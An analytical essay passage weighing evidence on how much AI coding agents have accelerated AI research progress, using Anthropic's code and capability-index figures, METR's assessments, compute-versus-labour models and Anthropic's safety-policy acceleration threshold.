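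Google DeepMind may be a lab that uses coding agents heavily but hasn't accelerated, which would make it a very useful comparison. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reportedly found steady growth on the company's own capability index despite widespread AI coding. If so, coding agents don't automatically speed up progress. But this is only weak evidence against METR's explanation, because the two companies' indices may contain different tests, and Google's researchers may use different agents or apply them to different work.

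### From eight times the code to twice the progress

The three main figures from Anthropic have different starting points, so they aren't steps in a single process in which most of the gain disappears between the code and the finished model, though they look that way.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 |
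| 4 times | Research staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | Working without AI |
| 1.9 times | Growth in the capability index since October 2025 | Growth from March 2024 to October 2025 |

Some of the difference between the poll and the code count comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. The code count includes this work, but the poll covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but Anthropic had left such work undone when it required too much of engineers' time, and the fixes probably did little to improve the next model.

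A discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives another reason to doubt that the extra code is all equally valuable. Suppose an engineer spends half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of this other work. Even instantaneous coding could then only double the amount of code. For the amount to rise eightfold, the other work must originally have taken no more than an eighth of the engineer's time, unless AI sped it up too or the new code needed less thought. All three explanations are probably true to some extent, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much each contributed.

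The difference between 4 times the output and about twice the progress is less puzzling, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which would have grown anyway. The table below uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that AI multiplies research labour but not research compute. The last three columns show the effect on overall progress if software had been supplying 38%, 50% or 65% of that progress, which covers the range of recent estimates of algorithmic progress.

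| Labour | Software progress | Overall, 38% software | Overall, 50% software | Overall, 65% software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 times | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

If the staff's estimate of 4 times the output were right, overall progress should be roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. That is a little below METR's main estimate but well within its range of uncertainty. So the smaller speedup in overall progress can be explained without a large shortage of research judgement.

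Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the labour it would require. She estimates that algorithmic progress must have become about 2 to 3 times as fast. Her simple model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squares this figure to get a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she thinks that after several months the gain may need to be about 10 times to keep up the pace. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

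Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. But both numbers are uncertain, and her calculation assumes that research compute did not grow faster than usual. If Anthropic increased research compute and labour by the same factor, a factor of 2.5 would be enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. A doubling of overall progress could therefore come from a modest gain in labour with many more chips, or from a much larger gain in labour without them.

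Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that its researchers are short of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if the compute objection is right.

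Research judgement could also be part of the explanation. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's essay said that AI made it faster to test product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, staff could honestly report doing four times as much work while the rate at which they found useful improvements rose much less. OpenAI's figures on planning fit this account, since people were still making nearly all the high-level decisions, but the figures don't show whether those decisions slowed the work down.

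Timing makes the comparison harder still. In a July note, METR (2026) described capability growth as a lagging measure because it appears only after a lab finishes a model. Some of the code merged in the spring of 2026 will have affected models that METR never saw, so the effect of today's automation could be larger than the 1.9 suggests.

Public data can't separate most of these explanations. Anthropic's poll gives a rough idea of how much the code count exaggerates productivity, but it relies on people's estimates of their own output. METR's tests of different analysis choices show that measurement error could be large. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effects of judgement from those of research compute, because the company hasn't published how much compute its experiments use or how often they lead to an improvement. METR's assurance about training compute is useful, but readers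 can't verify it.

If AI alone has made software progress 2.5 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the work that AI hasn't sped up took at most 40% of the original time. This suggests that AI can speed up a large part of research. But a 2.5-fold speedup is still well below Anthropic's conservative scenario, in which research would be more than 5 times as fast once AI did its share of the work 10 times faster.

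### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

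Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in that version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

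In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The measurements are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, although the public wording made the result sound clear.

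Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, by contrast, had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

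The filing therefore adds little to the evidence that automated engineering has already doubled the pace of progress. It does show that Anthropic takes its own forecasts seriously enough to act on them, and the company has all the data that readers of METR's assessment can't see. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks too.

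### Progress on work that is hard to check

A capability index can rise quickly because models are improving at the kinds of tasks it contains. Labs can most easily use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the connection to broader, real-world ability uncertain.

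Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its study of whether AI progress had accelerated. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, and those three mostly involved programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools, did not. This may be because labs haven't concentrated on having models work without tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

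METR next found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the length of largely software-based tasks that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation problems, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving on work that is harder to score.

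Models were much weaker on some tasks that required judgement. Designing new evaluations of AI systems is an ordinary part of AI research, but when METR asked models to do it, its own researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though that task has little to do with building a language model.

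So the index probably exaggerates how much faster models are improving overall. How much this matters for automated research is less clear, because so much of that research is easy to check. A model that becomes twice as good at speeding up training code helps its developers even if its judgment in philosophy hasn't improved. The index may also miss some progress, because the best models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to show improvement.

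The models' failure to design useful evaluations is a bigger problem for the argument that engineering is nearly enough. OpenAI lists writing evaluations as one of the steps needed to turn an idea into a better model, and says that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. If models can't write good evaluations, people will have to keep writing them, however quickly agents write the rest of the code.
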